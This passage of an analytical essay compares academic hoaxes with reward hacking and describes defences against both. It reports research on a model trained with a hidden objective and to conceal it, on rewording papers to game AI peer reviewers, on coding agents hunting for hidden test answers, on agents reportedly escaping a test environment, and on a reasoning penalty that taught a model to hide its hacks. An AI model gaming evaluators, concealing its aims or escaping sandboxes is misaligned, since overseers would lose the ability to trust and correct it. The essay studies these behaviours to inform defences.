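In 2025 Anthropic built a model that works more like those hoaxers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made up 52 flaws in reward models. One is that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Another is that they give lower scores to answers that suggest seeing a doctor.

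The team generated articles, memos and research abstracts that described these flaws as real, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. In a second stage, they rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and left the other five out of this stage.

It exploited those five as well, far more often than before the second stage, and it also picked up new ones. The team gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer code blocks, and then asked about an unrelated article on solar panels. The model put its answer in a needless code block. To check whether it would copy any preference it read about, the team tried articles that attributed such preferences to other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers. The model followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of the other groups.

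Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why it showed a 48th. The second stage of training produced much less of this behaviour without the documents. The documents alone had almost no effect, so the model could learn the evaluator's preferences without acting on them.

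Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got the same result with a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a different training method. The model also exploited flaws that the team had held back.

Anthropic's model learned the evaluator's preferences from the documents, much as Sokal learned a journal's preferences from back issues, and it could apply them to subjects on which it had never had feedback. The grievance studies hoaxers learned mainly from reviewers' comments, and their skill may not have carried over to sociology journals. Given an accurate list of what sociologists like, they would probably have used it, as the model used the article about code blocks.

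Unlike hoaxers, who choose to exploit an editor, this model exploited its evaluator only after its developers had rewarded it for 47 similar tricks. The experiment shows that training can produce a general habit of pleasing the evaluator, but not how often ordinary training does so.

### Four teams look for the hidden aim

The team also trained the model to hide what it was doing. One of the 52 invented flaws was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by flaws in training. Four groups of researchers, who knew none of this, then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

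| Team | What it could use | Time to the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training data and a tool for reading its internal activity | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | The model and its training data | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Never, after more than 14 hours | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main collection they could search. The first two teams used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and checked which features became active. One responded to flaws in reward models, and the training texts that activated it most strongly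 included the invented documents.

Team 3 started the model's replies with a fake private note, "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study that the invented documents cite as their source. The team planned to search the data for those terms, but first found one of the documents by luck while searching for a fictional person's name.

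Team 4 noticed a lot of odd behaviour and came close several times, but it identified fewer than 15% of the tricks and never found their cause. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to a corporate spy who does good work for the wrong reasons. Team 4 was in much the same position as Soave, who read "Dog Park" with a hoax in mind and still decided it was real. In both cases, the decisive evidence was outside the text.

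The four teams differed in size and experience, so their results can't show which method is best. Marks and colleagues found afterwards that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the internal tool in Team 1's solution. Questioning may also work less well on other models, since two ways of drawing out the secret sometimes worked on Anthropic's model but almost never on Sheshadri's version.

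The audit was also easier than a real one because Anthropic's team had left a written account of the secret in the training data. A model in a real audit would learn about evaluators from many scattered texts about AI training, none of them suspicious, so auditors might find no document that explained its behaviour.

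## Papers rewritten to please AI peer reviewers

AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI-generated reviews to the first stage of its 2026 process, and many human reviewers consult chatbots privately. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Lin Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Pangram estimated that AI wrote 21% of the reviews outright and that people wrote only 43% without its help. Even if those figures are somewhat off, an author can reasonably expect that an AI model will help judge a paper, and can ask another model to rewrite the paper to suit the reviewing model's preferences.

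Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which several conferences treat as misconduct. Ordinary rewording breaks no rule.

### The same research in different words

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Ming Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what AI reviewers like by rewording papers while trying to leave the research unchanged. The team took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and removed the authors' names. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then rewrote every paper along six dimensions, such as how confidently it claims to be new. For each dimension, they wrote one version in the direction the team called positive and one in the opposite direction.

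That makes 120 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 2,880 rewrites. Other rewrites combined all six positive directions or repeated the process, bringing the total to 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals. Five AI reviewers scored them on a ten-point scale, at a total cost of about $29,000.

Ming Li and colleagues had the same reviewer score each rewrite and its original under the same instructions, so a difference in score can't come from one paper having a better idea than another. Sokal submitted only one article, so his hoax couldn't show which of its features persuaded the editors.

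Rewriting each paper both ways also separates the effect of the slant from the effect of rewriting itself. One of the reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5, scored almost every kind of rewrite below the original. Under the standard instructions, its scores fell by an average of 0.15 points when GPT-5.5 made a paper's claims of novelty bolder and by 0.47 when GPT-5.5 made them more cautious. It therefore scored the bold versions higher than the cautious ones, though comparing only the bold versions with the originals would have suggested that it penalized boldness.

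### What raised the scores

The table gives average changes from the original, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two sets of reviewing instructions.

| Dimension | Positive version | Change | Opposite version | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses favourable comparisons | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty | Confident claims | +0.19 | Cautious claims | −0.35 | 0.54 |
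| Scope | Broad claims | +0.14 | Claims tied to what was tested | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Listed and signposted | +0.19 | Worked into the narrative | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | Formal | +0.14 | Plain | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Sophisticated | +0.02 | Simple | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Evidence, novelty and scope mattered most. The positive version scored 6 or more, at least a weak acceptance, more often than its opposite by 13 percentage points for evidence, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference, so a hoaxer trying to fool these reviewers would do better to sound confident.

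Most of the gap for novelty and scope comes from a penalty for caution. An honest author who hedges loses about a third of a point. The reward models that Fein's team tested had a similar bias against expressions of uncertainty.

Papers that human reviewers had rated highly were no more resistant to rewording than papers they had rated poorly. The AI reviewer's first score mattered more. Papers that started with low scores tended to rise whether the rewriters were trying to raise or lower the score, and papers that started with high scores tended to fall. Much of this is probably chance, since a reviewer that gives an unusually low score once will usually give a higher one the next time.

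The second, strict set of instructions told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. The rewritten papers' average score dropped from 6.30 to 4.93, but the reviewers became no less sensitive to wording. The gap for evidence framing widened from 0.46 points under the standard instructions to 0.72 under the strict ones.

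### Did the content stay the same?

The experiment works only if the research in each paper stayed the same, and the team checked this fairly lightly. The team told the rewriters to preserve the methods, reported numbers and findings. A program then looked for changes to citations, labels, links, image files, code, the bibliography and the equations it could recognise. If it found any, the rewriter had to repair them, and the team threw out versions that still failed.

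The program couldn't tell whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, and the rewriters were allowed to edit captions and tables. People inspected the anonymised originals but not the 4,080 rewrites. A model told to broaden a paper's claims "within the boundaries already supported" may sometimes have gone beyond them, and a reviewer that responded to the broader claims would be responding to a change in content.

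*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) set stricter limits on what could be changed. Its system was allowed to rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and to rephrase the methods and the analysis of results. It was not allowed to change data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. It still raised scores by more than a point.

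### Searching for the wording that scores best

Ming Li and colleagues counted every rewrite, including those that backfired. An author who wanted a high score would try several rewrites and keep the best, and two teams tested that strategy.

Lin Li and colleagues changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper in their sample. In most runs, a model wrote four new abstracts per round, reviewed the paper six times with each, and started the next round from the best one, trying 20 abstracts over five rounds. This is repeated best-of-N sampling in which an AI reviewer selects the winner. The team ran the search with three styles of rewriting: keeping the exact meaning, writing a fresh abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating.

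They tried this on 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. A paper counted as a success if eight reviews with the new abstract were significantly better than eight with the old one. About 38% of papers succeeded with at least one of the three styles. With three attempts at the usual 5% significance threshold, at most 15% would succeed by chance, so most of the effect is real. The successful papers gained an average of 1.31 points from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT-5.4 Mini. The search took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

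The fresh abstracts worked better than the exaggerated ones, so the search didn't depend on overclaiming. Abstracts tuned to one model also raised scores from others, though less often. The team had less success with 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*. Fresh abstracts worked on 20% of them with Gemini and on 5% with GPT-5.4 Mini, which is the rate expected by chance.

Yang and colleagues searched for ways to reframe a whole paper so that AI reviewers would view it more favourably. They used more than 500 recent preprints not yet published elsewhere, leaving out those with very low or very high scores. In each of up to eight rounds, their system read a set of AI reviews, chose from over 20 strategies, edited the paper and sent it back to the AI reviewer. It kept a new version only if the reviews described the paper's strengths more favourably without becoming much harsher about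 its weaknesses. Scores rose by 1.21 points on average across three reviewer models, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

The best strategies changed how the reviewer interpreted the work, for example by expanding the discussion or repositioning the paper among earlier research. Polishing sentences and reformatting tables helped much less. Emphasizing strengths worked reliably, but attempts to answer criticisms often backfired, and Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "easier to impress than to convince". The grievance studies hoaxers answered criticism more successfully, perhaps because they could add whatever a reviewer asked for, inventing data if necessary.

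Feedback doesn't always help. Ming Li and colleagues also gave their rewriters a review to work from, and on average the result scored slightly worse than a paper rewritten twice with no review. But the rewriting model wrote that review itself, and in most cases a different model later scored the paper. In Yang's main experiment, the same model edited and reviewed the paper, so the feedback reflected the preferences of the model that scored it.

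The gain also depended on which model did the rewriting. When Ming Li and colleagues combined all six positive directions in one rewrite, Claude Opus 4.8 raised scores by 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5 by only 0.03. A second pass with Opus added a little more, and a third added almost nothing.

### Rewriting compared with doing nothing

AI reviewers are noisy, so some papers will score higher on a second review even if nobody edits them. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) measured how many, using 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main computational linguistics conferences and rates papers from 1 to 5.

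They began by comparing AI reviews with human ones, using five models and five sets of instructions. Human reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31. The best combination of model and instructions, which used GPT-5.4, reached 0.28, but that figure is inflated because the team compared its score with whichever human score was closest. Its scores missed the human average by 0.71 points, while giving every paper a 2.5 would have missed by only 0.64.

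The team then had Qwen 3.6 revise the papers ten times in response to AI reviews, under three different instructions. For comparison, the team also had the unedited papers reviewed ten more times.

| What the editing model could do | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited paper) | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Edit freely, with no mention of fabrication | 25% | 44% | 31% |
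| Anything, including fabrication | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Superficial changes only | 22% | 42% | 36% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after superficial editing, but also for 27% with no editing. The editing therefore accounts for only about 9 percentage points, although the effect is statistically clear. The effect was larger among papers that the human review process had rejected, with 42% scoring higher after editing and 26% without it.

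Allowing the editing model to fabricate didn't help, which is surprising, since the grievance studies papers with invented data did better than the rest. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions made the papers inconsistent, or that the model's safety training held it back from inventing strong evidence.

This gain is much smaller than Yang's. This may be partly because Yang's system could discard an edit that made things worse, while Hatzel's built every round on the one before. The papers, models and scales also differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

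### Would the same changes sway people?

Nobody knows how human reviewers would judge the rewritten papers, because Ming Li and colleagues, Lin Li and colleagues, and Hatzel and colleagues didn't show them to any. Lin Li and colleagues assume that people would judge a paper's merit about the same with either abstract, and build this into their definition of the attack. They also warn that inflated AI reviews could shift some editors' recommendations from rejection towards acceptance. This is plausible, especially since repeated AI reviews agreed with one another more when given the new abstracts, and an editor may take such agreement for confidence. But they ran no experiment with editors.

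Hatzel and colleagues call it virtually impossible to get human reviews of a paper after editing it. It is certainly difficult, but Mahoney managed something similar, and his experiment is the closest evidence on human reviewers. His reviewers responded to favourable data but not to a favourable interpretation. If that holds generally, AI reviewers are easier to sway with framing than people are, though his experiment was small and used a single paper.

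More AI reviewers wouldn't necessarily make up for the missing humans. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers and found that the AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. As at *Sociétés*, extra reviewers add little if they share the editor's taste. Ming Li's five models mostly shared a preference for confident framing, but they rarely agreed on which papers gained from being rewritten. Averaging their scores might therefore remove some of the luck but leave the shared bias.

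### Better writing or bait?

A paper that explains its evidence well deserves some credit for it, so a higher score after rewriting isn't always a mistake. This is a problem for the largest effect in Ming Li's experiment. For the positive evidence version, the rewriter's instructions were to stress favourable results and to make clearer which methods, baselines and datasets the paper was comparing. The second change would help any reader, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the first. Yang's expanded discussions raise the same problem, since a thoughtful analysis of existing results can be useful.

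The novelty effect is harder to excuse. A confident claim is more accurate for some papers but not others, so a careful reviewer should sometimes prefer the cautious version. The AI reviewers on average preferred the confident version for more than 100 of the 120 papers, and so many authors are unlikely to have undersold their work.

The separate scores that ICLR asks for on presentation, soundness and contribution also suggest that the rewording worked as bait. In Lin Li's experiment, soundness and contribution rose more than presentation, and a standard measure of fluency didn't improve. Presentation should have gained most if the rewording had simply made the papers easier to read. In Ming Li's experiment, changes in the overall score mostly went along with changes in soundness and contribution. Neither result is conclusive, because a reader who finally understands a comparison may rightly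 think better of the research.

Ming Li's papers were ordinary submissions with no known flaws, so the experiment shows that framing changes a score but not whether it can get a bad paper accepted. Planting errors, as Leopold's team did with human reviewers, would test this more directly. An experimenter could add the same errors to the confident and cautious versions of each paper and count how many the AI reviewers catch in each.

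## Which defences worked for editors and for AI training

Bold wording can raise an AI model's score for a paper, but asking the same kind of model about facts can help an editor catch a fake. In *The New Age of Academic Fraud* (2026), the economic historian Mark Koyama describes a paper submitted to *Explorations in Economic History* about an election that never took place.

### The Ottoman election of 1918

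The paper was about whether growth in the textile industry had increased support for the radical left in the Ottoman constitutional elections of 1918. Its research question was sensible, and it used a recognised strategy for separating cause from coincidence, something economists look for early on. Koyama was about to send it to experts on the Ottoman Empire when he began to wonder whether the empire had held any elections in 1918, and in fact it had held none that year.

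He then asked Claude whether the author had simply got the date wrong. Claude noticed that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd, distance to Moscow and the share of Slavic speakers. Those controls make sense for Russia, which did elect an assembly in late 1917. The political parties in the paper had never existed, and some of its Ottoman districts had belonged to Greece for years. A map placed the events at a latitude of 62.5 degrees, far north of Turkey.

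With Claude's help, Koyama also found the original, a 2025 study of the Russian Revolution by Castañeda Dower and Markevich. The forger had reworded the text, which might have got it past a simple plagiarism check, but had copied the whole statistical analysis. Most of the references were to real papers on unrelated topics, and Claude's first guess was that the forger was selling citations.

The statistics looked competent because they came from a competent study, so a referee who knew the methods but not the history could easily have approved them. Koyama's question about 1918 had a definite answer that didn't depend on how well the author wrote. Asking an AI model for an overall score is much vaguer, and confident phrasing can influence the result. Su's judge likewise caused no more trouble once it only had to compare two answers.

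This is one case, though, and the forgery was careless. Koyama calls it "outlandish and incompetent". A forger who had changed Petrograd to Constantinople and picked a real election would have been harder to catch, and Koyama can't count the fakes he didn't notice. The Ottoman experts would probably have caught this one too, but only after taking the time to read it.

### Who pays for the checking

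Expert review and identity checks catch different hoaxes. A physicist could have warned the *Social Text* editors about Sokal's mathematics, but an identity check would have found nothing wrong because he used his real name and job. No expert could tell from the text of "Dog Park" that the dogs were invented, but its fictitious author couldn't prove that she existed. Asking for her field notes might also have exposed the hoax, because the hoaxers were unwilling to forge documents.

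Fact-checking takes editors' time, while much of the burden of identity checks falls on honest authors. Unknown authors bear the most, because an editor has no reason to check the identity of a writer they have known for twenty years.

Suppose a magazine gets 1,000 pitches from strangers, 20 of them from impostors, and asks every writer for a video call and an identity document. The check stops 90% of the impostors but also puts off 5% of the honest writers, perhaps because they need a pseudonym for their safety or have no online record to confirm who they are. The magazine stops 18 impostors and loses 49 honest writers. If 200 of the pitches came from impostors, the same check would stop 180 impostors and lose 40 honest writers, a much better trade-off. Nobody has published the real rates, so editors are guessing which situation they are in.

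Unknown authors already do worse than famous ones, as the experiment with Vernon Smith's name showed, and more checks would add to that disadvantage. Editors could reduce the harm by checking identities only after deciding to accept a text. A magazine that accepts 50 of 1,000 pitches would then check 50 people instead of all 1,000. It would still waste some time on impostors' drafts, but it wouldn't publish them.

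### Tests that a policy can't charm

The corresponding defence in AI training is to reward results that software can check. A test suite compares a program's output with the correct output, and a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a confident tone and tidy headings don't increase the reward in either case.

The tests must be better than the easy ones that Wen's policy learned to pass with wrong programs. Even with good tests, a model may obtain the right answer without working it out. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unseen problems in an environment from which the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Models searched the project's history for the later fix, then the stored files behind that history, and then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or the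 hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, which fits Lyu's finding that policies learned to cheat only where honest attempts usually failed.

The Ottoman paper took a similar shortcut by copying its results from someone who had done the work. Those results would have passed a check of the regressions alone, just as a program that a model copied from the official fix passes a test suite.

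Gui argues that the models learned this habit in earlier training environments where answers did leak. That is plausible, since they kept searching even where they couldn't succeed. But a capable model might also search without having been rewarded for it, so the failed searches don't show where the habit came from. Either way, sealing the environment protected the score but didn't stop the models from searching.

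The habit can have effects outside the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

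Much of what people ask of chatbots also has no checkable reward. No program can verify that a summary is fair or that personal advice is wise, so developers still need evaluators with tastes.

### Correcting a known bias

The simplest remedy for an evaluator's known weakness is to hide whatever triggers it, as journals do when they remove authors' names before review. Blind review would have removed the 42-point gap in recommended rejections between Inoua's name and Smith's, at least for that paper at that journal, but it also hides any accurate information that a good reputation gives about the work.

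Blind review would have kept Sokal's job title from influencing his reviewers, provided they didn't already know it. It doesn't protect against bait in the text itself, such as Tremblay's many quotations from Maffesoli. It can also interfere with identity checks, unless the editor does them and keeps the results from the reviewers.

Bait in the text is harder to hide from an evaluator, so the evaluator has to learn to disregard it. Telling AI reviewers to ignore presentation didn't work in the experiment with reworded conference papers. Bharadwaj and colleagues had more success by retraining reward models to resist the five kinds of bait they had identified. For each kind, they generated a version of an answer that contained more of it, labelled that version as worse, and added the pair to the training data, a method they call counterfactual data augmentation.

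| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the model disagreed with most people | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Average gap between how often models and people chose the bait | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |

The models kept their overall performance on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The improvements that the paper gives as 6.9% and 10.6% are in percentage points. In relative terms, retraining removed about a sixth of the disagreements and half of the gap.

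The gap can shrink much faster than the disagreements, because it compares only how often people and the reward model choose the bait. Suppose both choose the jargon version in 50 pairs out of 100. The gap is zero, but if the model chooses jargon in exactly the 50 pairs where people don't, they disagree on all 100. Retraining therefore brought how often the models chose jargon or lists closer to how often people did, but it did much less to help the models predict when people would want them.

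Adding pairs can also overcorrect, because each one trains the reward model to penalise a feature that people sometimes like. This may have happened to the newer reward models that Fein's team found penalising length. A lower error rate on a fixed set of pairs also doesn't guarantee a better policy, because a policy's outputs can concentrate where the reward model still makes mistakes.

### Looking for biases nobody has listed

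Bharadwaj's method needs a list of biases to start from. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for new ones. They used pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and worked in rounds:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add a known kind of bait, such as extra length.
2. The AI judge under test compares the two answers. When it picks the wrong one, it has to explain why, and then explain its explanation.
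3. The teacher reads these explanations and proposes biases that aren't on the list yet.
4. The teacher plants each proposed bait in the wrong answers of a separate test set. If the judge then makes more mistakes than before, the bias joins the list for the next round.

Evaluators are often wrong about their own reasons, as Atkinson's reviewers were. That matters less here because the explanations serve only as guesses, which the experiment in the last step tests.

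The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven fairly small open models used as judges. One was overrating new or unusual information, which resembles the AI reviewers' preference for bold claims of novelty. Another was favouring answers that copied the exact wording of a source. Adding features that exploited such biases raised the judges' average error rate from about 42.5% to about 49.4%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The increase was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, where the judges had originally been most accurate.

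The number of biases is less informative than it seems, because any rise in errors was enough to confirm one, and some rises may be noise. In one family of models, the count fell from 48 in the smallest model to 27 and then 19 in larger ones. But the bait raised the error rate by 10.1 points in the largest model and by only 4.5 in the smallest, which was already wrong almost half the time and so had little accuracy left to lose.

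Lai and colleagues report that training a judge on examples of the new biases made it less biased. They also used the method to build a harder test for judges, on which four out of five leading models did no better than guessing. An automated search can evidently find weaknesses that a fixed list would miss, but only those that a teacher model can describe. It might have missed the lone curly bracket that fooled Lyu's judges.

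Journals could copy the method by giving reviewers versions of a paper, each with different features planted as bait. Mahoney and Leopold did this by hand for one or two features at a time, but there are too few human reviewers to test 48 features.

### Fewer attempts and less feedback

Editors and developers can limit how many chances a producer has to find a weakness, even one they don't know about and so can't correct. Journals could allow fewer resubmissions. A strict limit would have stopped the Hooters paper, which one journal accepted after another had rejected it.

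It would also hurt honest authors, because reviewers sometimes reject good papers. Suppose authors submit 100 sound papers and 100 bad ones, and any journal accepts a sound paper half the time and a bad one a tenth of the time.

| Journals each author may try | Sound papers published | Bad papers published | Share of published papers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 3 | 88 | 27 | 24% |

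The limit on attempts keeps out 17 bad papers and 38 sound ones, which most editors would consider a poor trade. The trade looks better if each attempt helps bad papers more than good ones, as it might when a hoaxer is learning what reviewers want. I know of no trial that settles whether this happens. Journals would also have to share their rejections to enforce the limit.

Reviewers could also give less feedback. The grievance studies hoaxers would have learned much more slowly if reviewers had told them only yes or no. But honest authors rely on reviewers' comments to improve their work. Limiting feedback also achieves little when an AI model does the reviewing, because authors can consult a copy of it themselves. A conference can at least keep its choice of model secret, which should help somewhat because abstracts tuned to one model raised other models' scores less often.

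### Why a limit on drift can fail

The usual defence in RLHF is a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty is small when the policy slightly favours good answers and large when it constantly produces text that the starting model would almost never write, such as summaries ending in "pls halp".

True quality peaked and then fell as Gao's policies drifted from their starting point, so a penalty that stops a policy near the peak should help. But developers have to set the penalty's strength without knowing exactly where the peak is.

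*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the error grows. The policy can then leave nearly all its answers unchanged and very occasionally give one that receives an enormous, undeserved score.

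In an invented example, the starting model has a 1/t² chance of giving an answer whose score is too high by more than t points. The new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t, so their errors add at least 10 points to the average score, whatever the value of t.

| Error in the score, t | Chance under the starting model | Share of the new policy's answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
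| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

Larger errors allow the same gain with a smaller penalty. In the last row, somebody who read 1,000 of the policy's answers would have only a 1% chance of seeing a strange one. The policy's true quality is about the same as the starting model's, even though its average score is at least 10 points higher.

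This trick doesn't work when errors are normally distributed. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed (extreme ones are very rare) and independent of true quality, and if quality itself has no upper limit.

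The failure seems unlikely with the two fairly small reward models tested, since most of the evidence suggested light tails. A search for the text that would score highest with the larger model found one that scored only about two points above an average answer. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points for a divergence of more than 13. However, the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and real errors probably aren't independent of quality. The proof also shows only that policies with this failure exist, not that training would find one.

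Developers can rule out this failure by capping the score, because a judge that gives only 0 or 1 can't make an enormous error. But a cap doesn't stop ordinary reward hacking. Su's judge gave only 0 or 1, and a policy still exploited it.

Staying close to the starting model also preserves its faults. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models under a KL limit and measured how often they told lies that a detector missed. In most of the experiments, this rate depended about as much on how deceptive the starting model was as on how much the reward model favoured lies.

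### Correcting mistakes after release

Some hoaxes get past every check, and editors then depend on readers to notice them and on retraction to limit the damage. Acting quickly helps only somewhat, since the fake tan column found a large audience in about a day. A retraction also can't reach everyone who read and believed the original.

Developers can withdraw a model more completely. After OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, people who opened ChatGPT no longer got the sycophantic one. The rollback didn't undo decisions users had already made on the model's advice, and developers can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Withdrawal also depends on somebody noticing the fault. OpenAI noticed extreme flattery within days, but a slightly too agreeable model might have stayed in use for months.

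Audits look for faults that ordinary use may not reveal. Three of four teams found the hidden aim in Anthropic's test model, and all three had access to its training data. Outsiders usually lack that access, but they can still measure a model's behaviour. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests models from different developers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker's test for reward hacking puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

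| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA. Such large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking, but the results don't show which methods made the difference. Some models may also be better at recognising a test. The tracker might put pressure on the developers who did badly, though it is too new for anyone to have measured that.

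### Punishing the signs of cheating

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes mention there that they are about to take a shortcut. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* found that monitoring this reasoning can catch far more reward hacking than monitoring only the model's actions, even when the monitor is a weaker model. Developers may be tempted to go further and penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating.

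Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why Google avoids penalising a model's reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solutions that looked like hacks became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

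Suppose the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention about 11. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention about 46. Unmentioned hacks had therefore quadrupled, while mentioned hacks had fallen by only a tenth. Use of the words fell by more than half, much more than the mentions did, so the model probably also became less explicit when it did mention a hack. Someone who tracked only the words would have thought that cheating had fallen just as much.

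In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause. The run was small, Google analysed it afterwards, and the model never went into a product, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger runs.

Editors have unintentionally done something similar. They rejected the grievance studies hoaxers' first, crude papers out of hand, so the hoaxers made later ones less obviously absurd. An editor who rejects whatever an AI detector flags gives impostors a reason to run the detector themselves and reword the text until it passes. In both cases, the evaluator penalises a symptom that is easier to remove than the underlying fault.

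Lie detectors seem to work better if developers use them earlier, while labelling answers for the reward model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a simple detector on models' internal activity. It sent suspicious answers to a careful rater and the rest to a less careful one, who usually preferred an undetected lie to the truth. Both raters were simulated.

With a detector that caught at least 90% of lies, the larger models became more truthful, telling fewer undetected lies after reinforcement learning than before it. At a 99% detection rate, the largest model still told undetected lies in 14% of its answers and the smallest in 34%. The experiment's conditions were easier than those of real training, because every comparison paired a true answer with a deceptive one. When the detector was trained on a different kind of data, it also flagged many truthful answers, in some cases more than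 half.

### Which defences have the best evidence

The following ranking is a judgement about the evidence, not about how much each defence might achieve.

| Rank | Defence | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correcting a known bias | A randomised comparison of blind and named review, and before-and-after tests of reward models | One paper at one journal, and no test of the policies that would result |
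| 2 | Lie detectors during labelling | Controlled training runs on 11 models | Simulated raters and artificial pairs |
| 3 | Limiting optimisation | Repeated measurements of quality falling as policies drift | No trials at journals, and a penalty that can fail |
| 4 | Checking facts outside the text | Individual cases, and tests of coding models | No count of the fakes that such checks miss |
| 5 | Scrutiny after acceptance | Individual cases and one audit of a test model | Nobody knows what stays hidden |
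| 6 | Penalising visible signs of cheating | One small training run | The evidence suggests that it backfires |

Fact-checking ranks low because researchers have hardly tested it against hoaxes, but an editor with time for only one of these defences should probably still choose it. Koyama's question about 1918 was enough to reject the paper. Retraining reward models has much better evidence behind it, but the retrained models still disagreed with most people on nearly a third of the difficult pairs.
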